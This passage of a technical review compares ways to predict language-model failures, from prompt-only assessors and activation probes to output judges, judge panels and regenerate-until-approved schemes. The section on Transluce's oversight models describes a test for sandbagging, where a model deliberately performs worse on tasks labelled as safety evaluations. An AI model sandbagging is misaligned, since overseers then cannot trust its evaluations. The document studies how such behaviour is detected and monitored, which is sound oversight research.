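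The results were worse under distribution shift. When Pacchiardi and colleagues applied the same assessors to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning problems, the regions were smaller and calibration worsened most. The best pairs on MMLU-Pro were not the best on the new problems, so an operator can't assume that the best assessor for one kind of question will be the best for another.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the worst mistakes of one of the best assessors, which predicted GPT-4o's results. The questions GPT-4o got right when the assessor predicted failure were very long, and many were about law or engineering. Those it got wrong when the assessor predicted success were short and often looked easy. The researchers attribute these mismatches to GPT-4o, since the assessor's estimates seem reasonable. But the pattern would also fit an assessor that relied heavily on length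 and subject matter and had learned little about what makes one short question harder than another.

Prompt length is a useful baseline. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), it achieved an AUROC of 0.657 on its own in predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests. Lugoloobi and colleagues compare their probes with two baselines, one using only word count and the other using word frequencies. Both baselines take minutes to build. An assessor that can't beat them on the operator's own records doesn't justify its extra complexity.

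### Asking the subject to forecast its own grade

The subject model can also act as its own assessor, but *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that models were comparatively unreliable at rating their own skill from a description of the task. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested whether past results can improve these self-assessments.

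Ashley and colleagues used eleven models with 0.9 to 120 billion parameters and five datasets, covering medical questions, factual trivia, competition mathematics, university exam questions and scientific programming. A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, graded every answer as "great", "ok" or "bad". Each model had to predict its grade in one word, without attempting the question. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the second condition, it also included a *report card*, which listed the model's most common grade on each dataset and in each exam subject. In the third condition, they fine-tuned four small models on questions paired with the judge's grades.

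The small models typically did no better zero-shot than random guessing, while models trained to reason step by step often did better. The table shows how much the four small models' forecasts changed from their zero-shot accuracy, in percentage points averaged over the five datasets.

| Model | With a report card | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | −10 | −2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +55 | +52 |
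| Llama 3.2 3B | +7 | +24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | +7 |

The paper's reported gains of "up to 55% and 52%" are both for Llama 3.2 1B. Across all eleven models, the report card raised accuracy by an average of 13 points and a median of 8. These figures are rough because the zero-shot forecasts were for the training questions, while the forecasts made with the report card were for the test questions. The mathematics dataset also had only eight test questions, so each one changes its accuracy by 12.5 points.

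Llama 3.2 1B probably gained so much because its most common grade was "bad" on four of the five datasets. With this information on its report card, it could score well by predicting "bad" nearly every time. Its smallest gain, both with the report card and after fine-tuning, was on the trivia dataset, where its most common grade was "ok". Ashley and colleagues compare the forecasts with random guessing. A harder and more useful baseline would be always predicting the subject's most common grade on the dataset, which needs no language model. A hospital whose questions are all about doses can't use a report card with one grade for dosing to tell the risky questions from the rest.

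The methods did worst on SciCode, the scientific programming dataset. The report card lowered accuracy there for six of the eleven models, and fine-tuning lowered it for two of the four. Ashley and colleagues suspect that the judge was not good enough to grade scientific code, in which case the poor results came from bad labels rather than bad forecasting.

The grading method also affects what the forecasts mean. The judge saw all the models' answers to a question side by side, together with any reference answer. When it graded each answer separately, the grades differed less between models. Ashley and colleagues conclude that judges evaluate answers poorly in isolation. That is plausible, since a weak answer is easier to recognise next to a strong one, but the experiment measured only the spread of the grades, not their accuracy. Grading side by side also makes the labels partly relative,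 so the same answer might earn a better grade alongside weaker ones. An operator with a single subject would have to grade answers separately or generate others for comparison.

A self-forecast needs no access to the subject's internals, and the report card works even with closed models. But the card must accompany every question, and shortening it made the forecasts noticeably less accurate. Fine-tuning avoids this, but the operator must then maintain a second copy of the model or accept some loss in answer quality. Ashley and colleagues call the work a feasibility study and did not test a complete system that sends questions to a larger model when the forecast is poor.

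### Reading the subject's activations

In the code study that used prompt length as a baseline, a linear probe on the activations at the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass its unit tests. The probe's AUROC, averaged over 50 random splits, was 0.881, far above the 0.657 for prompt length. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used general trivia to train probes in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, and they did better than both the models' stated confidence and baselines without access to the activations.

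Training a linear probe takes little computation. Lugoloobi and colleagues leave the subject unchanged and record its activations for each prompt at every layer, and at each of the few token positions that the chat format adds after the user's instruction. They train a probe for every combination of layer and position. Each probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They then select one probe and evaluate it once on the test set. A model with 40 layers and five positions would have 200 candidates, and picking the best one on the test set would make even useless probes look good.

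Probes can predict more than correctness. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) uses the activations on the prompt to forecast the activations during the answer, then applies probes trained to detect behaviours in real answers. On new prompts, one version had a higher AUPRC than a probe applied directly to the prompt in all four test groups, though some gains were small.

| Kind of assessor | Access it needs | Work for each input |
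|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the text | Past results of the subject | A small calculation, sometimes with an embedding |
| Forecast by the subject | Ability to prompt the subject | A short extra call, longer with a report card |
| Probe on the prompt | The subject's activations | The subject reads the prompt but generates nothing |

If the operator accepts the question, the probe adds almost no compute, because the subject has to read the prompt anyway. If the operator rejects it, the compute spent reading the prompt is wasted, but the subject skips generation, which usually takes more. Companies that sell their models through an interface generally don't expose activations, so most of their customers can't use a probe. A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on, while a text classifier can at least reuse its features and pool records from several subjects.

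### Transluce's plan for larger predictors

Each of these assessors predicts one kind of outcome, such as a grade or a passed test. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train large models that predict the results of many different experiments on a subject. When Transluce published the plan in July 2026, its milestones were results that Steinhardt hoped to see, and many details might still change.

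Each experiment would be a short Python program that does something to the subject, measures the effect and prints the results. One example tests for *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The program generates coding tasks that fit a description and gives each one to the subject twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation. A judge rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10, and the program prints whether replies to the labelled tasks scored more than 1.5 points lower on average.

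The oversight model would learn to predict each printed value from the code and the values printed before it. If the program prints the description of the tasks first, the model has to predict whether the subject will sandbag on them, which is an assessor's job. If it prints the result first, the model has to suggest tasks on which the subject sandbags. The same training would produce both a predictor of failures and a tool for finding them. A human could run the code to check any suggestion.

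Transluce aims for about 100,000 programs based on published machine-learning experiments, with about 10,000 sets of inputs each. That comes to roughly a trillion tokens of training text on one subject. Transluce plans to start with about 10,000 training sequences for a single task and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and to continue only if the predictions improve as expected. In the September talk *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2026) reported initial results, including oversight assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. In November, Transluce added a study of predicting the effects of fine-tuning to its *Research* page.

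Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because every printed value comes from running the program. Each value does record what the program printed, but in the sandbagging example that value is a judge's rating, so the model would also learn the judge's mistakes, like any assessor trained on a judge's grades. Steinhardt also warns that if the programs run mostly on unnatural inputs, the model's suggestions will be poor, even though every recorded result is correct.

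## Building a judge that reads the output

Reading the output helps a judge more if the judge can detect bad outputs, and its ability to do so varies with the question and with the model that answered it.

### Five kinds of judge

| Kind | Reads | Returns | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | The output and a rule | Pass or fail | Anything a program can test, such as a dose limit |
| Prompted language model | Instructions, the output and usually the prompt | A verdict or score, often with reasons | Open-ended outputs and definitions that still change |
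| Fine-tuned guard | Prompt and response | A label or probability | One fixed definition and heavy traffic |
| Reasoning verifier | A problem and a worked solution | Its own reasoning, then a verdict | Mathematics, logic and other questions with a definite answer |
| Judge on activations | The activations of a model that has read the output | A label or probability | Large volumes, if the operator can run an open-weight model |

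A deterministic check, such as a program that redoes the pharmacist's multiplication, can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, graded mathematics with a program and added a language-model judge to reduce how often correct answers were rejected. Some programs are almost never wrong within a narrow range. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, count the proof checker Lean as a perfect verifier, but note that it can't process every mathematical proof.

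A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with instructions for judging outputs. A typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains the question, the response, the criteria, and instructions to analyze the response step by step and then score it from 1 to 10. The operator can change the definition of failure by editing a sentence in the prompt.

The model being tested can also judge its own answers. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked five small models whether their own multiple-choice answers were correct, and compared this self-check with the average log-probability they had given to the words of the answer. On science exam questions, the self-check raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.555 to 0.886. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen's AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and TinyLlama's fell from 0.562 to 0.363,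 well below chance. Rewording the request changed one model's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. The total log-probability of the answer is worth trying first, because it needs no second call to the model and was often a better signal than the self-check on the misconception questions.

A fine-tuned guard, such as WildGuard when it reads responses, learns what to flag from labelled examples, so adding a rule requires new labels and more training. Purpose-built judges did poorly in Biskupski and Kleber's comparison, so specialised training doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

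A judge that uses activations can grade a closed model's answers, because the activations can come from a different model run on the finished answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, had DeepSeek-V3 grade answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and factual accuracy. They then gave the same grading prompts to models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers on those models' activations to reproduce the grades. On most tasks, the classifiers did far better than the same small models prompted for a grade. The classifiers typically needed fewer than 100 examples per grade.

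### What to show the judge and what to ask for

A judge usually needs the prompt, since "yes, twice a day is fine" may be right for one drug and dangerous for another, but it doesn't always need the rest of the conversation. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a model that abandoned correct answers when the user insisted on a wrong one. Their judges saw only the original question and the final answer, so the user's insistence could not sway them. Watts and Sokol didn't test judges that saw the whole exchange, so we don't know how much hiding it helped.

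A reference answer helps more reliably. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), judges scored answers one at a time, and the researchers checked whether the better answer got the higher score. Adding a reference raised the average accuracy of 11 open models acting as judges from 67.8% to 73.6%. In deployment, the hospital will rarely have a reference answer, because it uses the assistant for questions it hasn't already answered. Giving the judge a relevant page from the formulary may provide some of the same benefit.

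A judge that compares two answers can pick the better one, but both may be wrong. Comparison also introduces *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does. This doubles the number of judge calls. For a gate that has to accept or reject a single output, comparison makes sense only if the system already generates several answers.

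A gate needs only two outcomes, so an operator gains little by asking the judge for finer grades and then choosing a cut-off. The activation-based judges of Li, Zhang and colleagues reached an F1 of 80–90% when they only had to separate good answers from poor ones, but about 50–60% on a five-point scale. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a five-point scale has more ways to be wrong. A yes-or-no question can still produce a ranking if the judge's interface exposes token probabilities. Phalod used the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the score.

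### Which answers a judge gets right

Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models, ranging from a 2-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges had no reference answers. They wrote out their reasoning and then marked each answer correct or incorrect.

Judges accepted most correct answers on easy problems and fewer on hard ones, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend with difficulty. This seems to be because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, their own solution is more likely to be wrong, and they then reject a correct answer for disagreeing with it. Of the verdicts that rejected a correct answer on a hard problem, 39.1% contained such a mistake. This may also be why a reference answer helps, since the judge no longer has to produce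 its own.

The model that wrote the answer had more effect on whether judges caught errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, while stronger ones tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

This affects anyone who upgrades the subject and keeps the same judge. Suppose the old model gets 40 answers in 100 wrong and the new one 10, and the judge's recall falls from 68% to 17%, as it did between those two models. The judge then misses about 8 wrong answers instead of about 13. The upgrade still helps, but the judge now catches only about 2 of the 10 wrong answers.

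Using a more capable judge does not always help. Judges that were better at solving problems were also better at judging them overall, and the relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics, though, the average of the two success rates (accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones) levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. These models are now old, and newer judges will find many of the same problems easy. The dependence on the subject's strength is more likely to last, because subjects improve too.

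### Detecting an error and predicting a failure

Even a judge that finds every mistake may not be able to predict which runs will fail. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of one step with a wrong one, such as a figure ten times too large. They trained linear probes to detect from a model's activations whether the text so far contained such an error. The AUROC was above 0.98 for every model, and above 0.91 for kinds of error absent from the probe's training data.

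They then used the same probes to predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. The probes fired on nearly every run with an inserted error, so they could not separate runs in which the error carried through to the final answer from runs in which the model recovered.

The experiment has two limitations. The probes were trained to find errors, so a probe trained on final outcomes might do better. Also, most of the models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, solved only 23–31% of the problems even without an inserted error. The errors lowered this by only 4 to 8 percentage points, so they added few failures for a probe to predict.

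Still, the distinction matters for what an operator does with an alarm. Goel and colleagues had the models redo the suspect step, which broke correct runs almost as often as it fixed wrong ones. A gentler method generated several versions of the next step and kept the one whose activations looked least like an error. On Llama-3.1-8B it fixed four runs and broke none, but that is a tiny sample. A judge that stops every run containing a mistake will also stop runs that would have ended well, so its recall and precision should be measured against final outcomes.

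### Does a judge favour its own output?

Several studies have found that language models prefer their own answers when they act as judges. Much of this preference comes from uncertainty about which answer is correct. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also be unable to tell its wrong answer from a correct one, so it will sometimes pick its own even without a bias toward it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across repeats of four earlier studies, the judges' votes for these substitutes accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remainder varied. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more support than other models' wrong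 answers, while the difference for Llama-3.1-8B was close to zero.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as equally good. They counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of such pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose a designated one in 43%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others and three showed no clear bias. The answers were equally good only in the opinion of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of these differences may reflect a disagreement about quality.

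Position bias can be strong. In the same data, when neither answer was its own, Llama-3.2-3B chose the designated answer in both orders for only 0.7% of pairs, which suggests that position decided nearly all its verdicts.

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average, so most of it remained. Asking the judge to reason step by step is less dependable. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, particularly for Qwen models. Because the direction of the bias varies, it makes sense for operators to test the judge they plan to use. For a pass-or-fail judge, they can compare how often it passes wrong answers from the subject and from another model on the same questions.

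### Regenerating until an output passes

A system needs a judge to keep generating answers until one passes. Watts and Sokol worked out how much computation this takes and how many failures remain.

In their method, the subject generates an answer and *n* separate calls to a checking model each approve or reject it. If at least *k* approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and starts again. If each check approves an answer with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance that the answer passes is

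P(a) = Σ C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* checks out of *n*. Let *b* be the share of generated answers that are bad, and let P_bad and P_good be the chances that a bad and a good answer pass. The share of attempts that end in a release is

R = b × P_bad + (1 − b) × P_good.

The failure rate among released answers is then b × P_bad / R. If one check takes *c* times as much compute as one generation, a released answer takes as much compute as (1 + n × c) / R generations on average.

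Their first test used a quadratic equation whose answer is 7. GPT-4o-mini nearly always solved it, but when the user insisted that the answer was 5, it ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 runs. Each answer then went through 50 checks by the same model. The checks approved correct answers 1,386 times out of 1,900 (73%) and wrong ones 640 times out of 3,100 (21%). One check cost 0.293 times as much as a generation. With six checks per answer, the formulas give:

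| | 3 approvals needed | 4 approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that pass | 95.1% | 79.7% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Attempts that end in a release | 42.8% | 31.5% |
| Failures among released answers | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| Cost per released answer, in generations | 6.5 | 8.8 |

Requiring one more approval removes about three-quarters of the remaining failures and increases the number of generations by about a third. In Watts and Sokol's run of 1,000 released answers, 15.6% were wrong and the system used an average of 6.6 generations. They give the threshold as four approvals, but both their predictions and these results fit a threshold of three. Running the checks one after another would save money, because the system can stop once the outcome is certain.

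The formulas treat all bad answers as equally easy to catch. In the second test, a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password secret, and 3.2% of the released replies leaked something about it, compared with a prediction of 2.2%. The checks passed 32 of the 168 leaking replies, or 19%, compared with 8% under the formula. The failure rate still stayed fairly low because the chatbot leaked less often than it had in the sample used for the prediction.

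Watts and Sokol's second estimate uses a separate approval rate for each sampled answer. In the mathematics test, this raised the extra compute needed for each tenfold reduction in failures from 3.8 to 9.9 generations. They prove that failures keep falling exponentially as compute increases, provided that the answer most likely to be approved is a good one. On that basis, they project a failure rate of one in a trillion at 109 times the compute of a single generation. A sample of 100 answers is too small to support that projection, because it can easily miss a rare bad answer that has the highest approval rate.

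Errors that all the checks share limit how far additional checks can reduce the failure rate. Suppose, in the mathematics example, that one wrong answer in ten is so convincing that the checks approve it as often as a correct one, while the average approval rate for wrong answers stays the same. Six checks with three approvals would then leave 19% failures instead of 15.5%. More checks could never bring this below 14%, because the convincing wrong answers would still pass as often as the correct ones.

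Regeneration also can't help with a question that the subject always gets wrong. If *b* is 1, every released answer is a failure, and the system keeps generating new answers until the judge wrongly accepts one. Capping the number of attempts and then passing the question to a human limits both problems.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using different models as judges reduces shared errors, but less than one might hope. A common measure is the *effective number of votes*, n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten votes if ρ is 0, but only as one if ρ is 1.

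*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with known preferences. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 votes. Using judges from different companies made little difference, since frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another. The correlation between frontier and small open-weight models was much lower, at 0.07.

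More independent votes don't always mean better verdicts. On one dataset, a mixed panel of eleven frontier and open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes and was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier judges alone were right 93.3% of the time. On a safety dataset, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the frontier judges.

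In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in a pair relate. Together, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The sentence pairs were chosen to vary in how much people disagreed about them, so some of the apparent errors are probably matters of opinion, but a unanimous panel is still much weaker evidence than it looks.

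Panels can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online products. The combinations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. It makes sense to find the best single judge first and add a second only if it catches failures the first misses.

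### Weighting weak verifiers

If judges differ a lot in quality, the bad ones can outweigh the good ones in a plain average. Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, weights each judge without needing many labels. It turns each judge's scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the least useful judges and measures how often the others agree. Judges that are usually right agree with one another more often than chance. Weaver works out each judge's accuracy from these agreement rates and an estimate of how many answers are correct, which needs labels for only about 1% of the questions.

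In one experiment, Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. Thirty-three judges, including *reward models* (models trained to score responses), then helped choose one answer to each question.

| Way of choosing an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
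| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect judge | 91.9% |

Kohli, by contrast, found that cleverer ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The two results are compatible because Kohli's nine judges were all between 64% and 72% accurate on the main dataset, so there was little to gain from weighting them differently, whereas the success rates of Weaver's judges differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

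Weaver can weight judges wrongly when they share errors, because it assumes that their votes are independent once the answer's correctness is known. Two judges that make the same mistakes will often agree, and Weaver will count this agreement as evidence that both are accurate. A few hundred human labels on the operator's own cases would show whether the weights are badly wrong.

Running dozens of judges on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also fine-tuned a single judge with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined score from the question and answer. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for judging by 99.97%. They trained and tested it on different parts of the same benchmarks, so an operator with other kinds of questions would need to train a new one.

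## Testing both on the same cases

An operator choosing between an assessor and a judge needs results for both on the same requests, scored against the same labels. Few studies provide them, but part of the answer follows from probability alone, so this section starts there.

### How much the output can add

For one input x, let q be the probability that the subject fails. If an assessor predicts a risk of p, its expected squared error is

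q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If the assessor predicts exactly q, the term (p − q)² is zero, but the term q(1 − q) remains because it comes from the subject's randomness. The best Brier score an input-only check can reach is therefore E[q(1 − q)], the average of that remaining term over all inputs.

A judge also has the output o. Let r be the probability of failure given both x and o. By the same argument, the best possible score for a judge is E[r(1 − r)]. Over the outputs that the subject might produce for x, r averages q, so the judge's advantage on that input is

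q(1 − q) − E[r(1 − r) | x] = E[r² | x] − q² = Var(r | x).

Averaged over all inputs, the ideal gain is E[Var(r | x)]. A variance is never negative, so an ideal predictor does at least as well after the run as before it, as stated earlier.

Suppose the hospital's assistant gets the pharmacist's dose wrong in three runs out of ten. Before the run, the best forecast is a 30% risk, with an expected squared error of 0.21. After the run, a judge that always recognises a wrong dose puts the risk at 0 or 1 and has no error, so seeing the output reduces the expected squared error by 0.21. If the assistant gave the same wrong dose every time, q would be 1 and the best forecast would already have no error, so seeing the output would not improve it.

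The ideal gain is therefore zero for a subject that always gives the same output to the same input. Real assessors still make mistakes on such subjects because they can't work out q from the input. An assessor that uses only a few features of the text also can't distinguish between inputs that share those features. It can at best predict the average failure rate of each such group, so its limit is worse than E[q(1 − q)]. In practice, a judge's advantage comes from both the subject's randomness and any information in the input that the assessor didn't use.

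In a larger example, the subject receives 1,000 requests. It fails with probability 0.01 on 900 of them and 0.30 on the other 100, which gives 9 + 30 = 39 expected failures. An ideal input-only assessor can identify each request's group but can't predict which requests within a group will fail. If it flags the 100 risky requests, it catches 30 of the 39 expected failures. To be sure of catching the other nine, it would have to flag all 1,000 requests. Its AUROC is 0.85 and its Brier score is 0.030, the best any input-only check can achieve. Always predicting a 3.9% chance of failure gives a Brier score of 0.037.

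| Check | Requests flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal assessor | 100 | 77% | 30% |
| Judge with 90% recall and 2% false alarms | 54 | 90% | 65% |
| Judge with 50% recall and 5% false alarms | 68 | 50% | 29% |

The better judge catches more failures than the ideal assessor, with about half as many flags. But the weaker judge has lower recall and precision than the ideal assessor, even though it reads more. This can happen because the derivation ranks ideal predictors, and a real judge may be unable to use what it reads. The customer-service judge that caught about one defect in five would rank even lower in this table. The coding models that reviewed finished patches predicted success no better than they had from the task alone.

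### Seven models on the same prompts

For unsafe behaviour, Mishra and colleagues directly compared the labels of prompts and responses in their seven-model corpus. The two labels matched in only about half of the pairs, hardly more than by chance (kappa 0.06). Most of the mismatches were harmless responses to prompts labelled malicious, and at least 93% of all responses to such prompts were harmless.

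Failures clustered by model family to some extent. Of the 509 prompts that made at least one model fail, 43 made all three Gemma models fail but no Llama or Qwen model. The rate of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model was safer in the Llama and Qwen families, but the largest Gemma model was the least safe in its family, so size was a poor predictor of safety.

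A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged every response, and two human annotators checked 1,050 of the pairs. The judge agreed with the first annotator on 95% of the pairs and with the second on 93%, at least as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Most of that agreement was on harmless responses. The judge marked 163 pairs as harmful, the first annotator marked 161 and the second marked 103. These counts and agreement rates imply that the first annotator rejected 25 of the judge's 163 harmful labels and the second rejected 69, so between 15% and 42% of those labels are wrong, depending on whose reading of harm is right. The gap between prompts and responses does not depend on the judge, because the prompt labels matched the annotators' own labels in only 57% and 61% of the pairs.

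Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers on prompts paired with their responses. They tested each classifier twice on 6,998 new pairs, once with the response and once without it, and chose a separate threshold for each test. Harmful pairs made up 3.56% of the test set, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.036.

| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | Precision / recall | AUPRC, with response | Precision / recall |
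|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 47% / 61% | 0.683 | 64% / 76% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 46% / 67% | 0.646 | 61% / 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 7% / 85% | 0.885 | 75% / 88% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 49% / 59% | 0.685 | 58% / 76% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 48% / 61% | 0.706 | 60% / 72% |

Every classifier did better when given the response as well as the prompt. The test set contained about 249 harmful pairs. Given both, Llama Guard caught about 218 of them and raised 73 false alarms. LAYA, which had the highest AUPRC in the prompt-only test, caught about 153 and raised 167 false alarms.

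The main caveat is that Mishra and colleagues withheld responses from classifiers that had learned to read them, rather than training a classifier on prompts alone. Llama Guard's drop to 0.052 probably reflects its reliance on the response, and is weak evidence of how much can be predicted from a prompt. The other four classifiers scored between 0.19 and 0.31 higher with the response, but one trained on prompts alone might close some of that gap.

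Unlike an assessor, these classifiers also didn't know which of the seven models would answer, because the prompt alone doesn't reveal it. Suppose a check knew exactly which 509 prompts draw a harmful response from at least one model, but not which model was answering. If it flagged those prompts for every model, it would catch all 1,535 harmful responses but also flag about 2,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 43%. It could raise its precision only by skipping prompts that draw harmful responses from few models, which would lower its recall. The four classifiers that worked from the prompt had a precision of 46–49%, so part of their poor performance came from a limit on any classifier that doesn't know which model is answering. An operator with only one model doesn't face this limit, because every evaluation record concerns that model.

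Guards used without further training did much worse than the trained ones. WildGuard's AUPRC was 0.041 from the prompt alone and 0.615 with the response, and Llama Guard's was 0.037 and 0.252. The other three gained little from the response. So reading the output helps much only if the classifier has learned to judge responses, preferably under the operator's own definition of harm.

### Two comparisons for wrong answers

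For correctness, the output can add much less. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3.5 models to predict whether an answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. One probe used the activations just before generation began, and the other used those one token later. They used 1,000 questions and included both instruction-tuned models, which have learned to follow requests, and base models, which have only learned to continue text.

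| Model size | Instruction-tuned: before | After one token | Base: before | After one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.637 | 0.626 | 0.602 | 0.610 |
| 2B | 0.716 | 0.730 | 0.691 | 0.771 |
| 4B | 0.798 | 0.819 | 0.750 | 0.784 |
| 9B | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.843 |

For the instruction-tuned models, the AUROC rose by 0.005 on average, and it fell for two of the four. Changes this small could easily be noise. For the base models, it rose by 0.030 on average, mostly because of the 2-billion-parameter model. On short open questions, base models often began with a blank line instead of an answer. If they did the same here, the probe after one token was closer to the start of the answer, which may explain their larger gain.

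The derivation explains why the instruction-tuned models gained so little. Yeom and colleagues always had the models choose the most likely next token, so the question determined the answer and the ideal gain was zero. The model had also done nearly all of its computation on the question before it wrote a letter, and both probes relied on the same model's knowledge. A judge with an answer key or a page from the formulary would have gained a great deal from seeing the letter. The result shows that a model's own activations are only slightly more informative about its correctness after a one-token answer than before it.

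*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) found a larger difference on questions with short open answers. The experiment used five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and six question datasets. For each question, the model wrote five clarified versions and answered each ten times. The model failed a question if none of its 50 answers matched the correct one. The results for the checks, averaged over 29 pairs of model and dataset, are below.

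| Check | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the question | The question only | 0.649 |
| Good–Turing estimate of unseen answers | 50 answers | 0.550 |
| Share of the most common answer | 50 answers | 0.585 |
| Variety of answers within each version of the question | 50 answers | 0.696 |
| Logistic regression, trained separately for each pair | Features available after generation | 0.716 |
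| Detector trained on the other pairs | 15 features of the question and answers | 0.780 |

The headline AUROC is 0.649 before generation and 0.780 after it, but the two checks learned from different data. The question-only classifier learned from half of the questions for one model and dataset. The detector learned from all the other model-dataset pairs, which include the same questions answered by other models. Those models' success or failure matched on roughly four questions in five, so the detector could learn that a particular question was hard and then be tested on the same question. The first language-model assessor avoided this mistake. Leaving out every model from the subject's own family lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.751, but other families had still answered the same questions. The logistic regression trained for each pair is the closer comparison, and it reduces the gain from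 0.131 to 0.067.

Two of the checks in the table used 50 answers and still did worse than the classifier that had only the question. The share of answers that match the most common one measures consistency, and a model that has learned something false will repeat it consistently. In one of Azizi's examples, 72% of Qwen3-8B's answers placed the Museum of Bags and Purses in Antwerp and the rest placed it in Madrid, but it is in Amsterdam.

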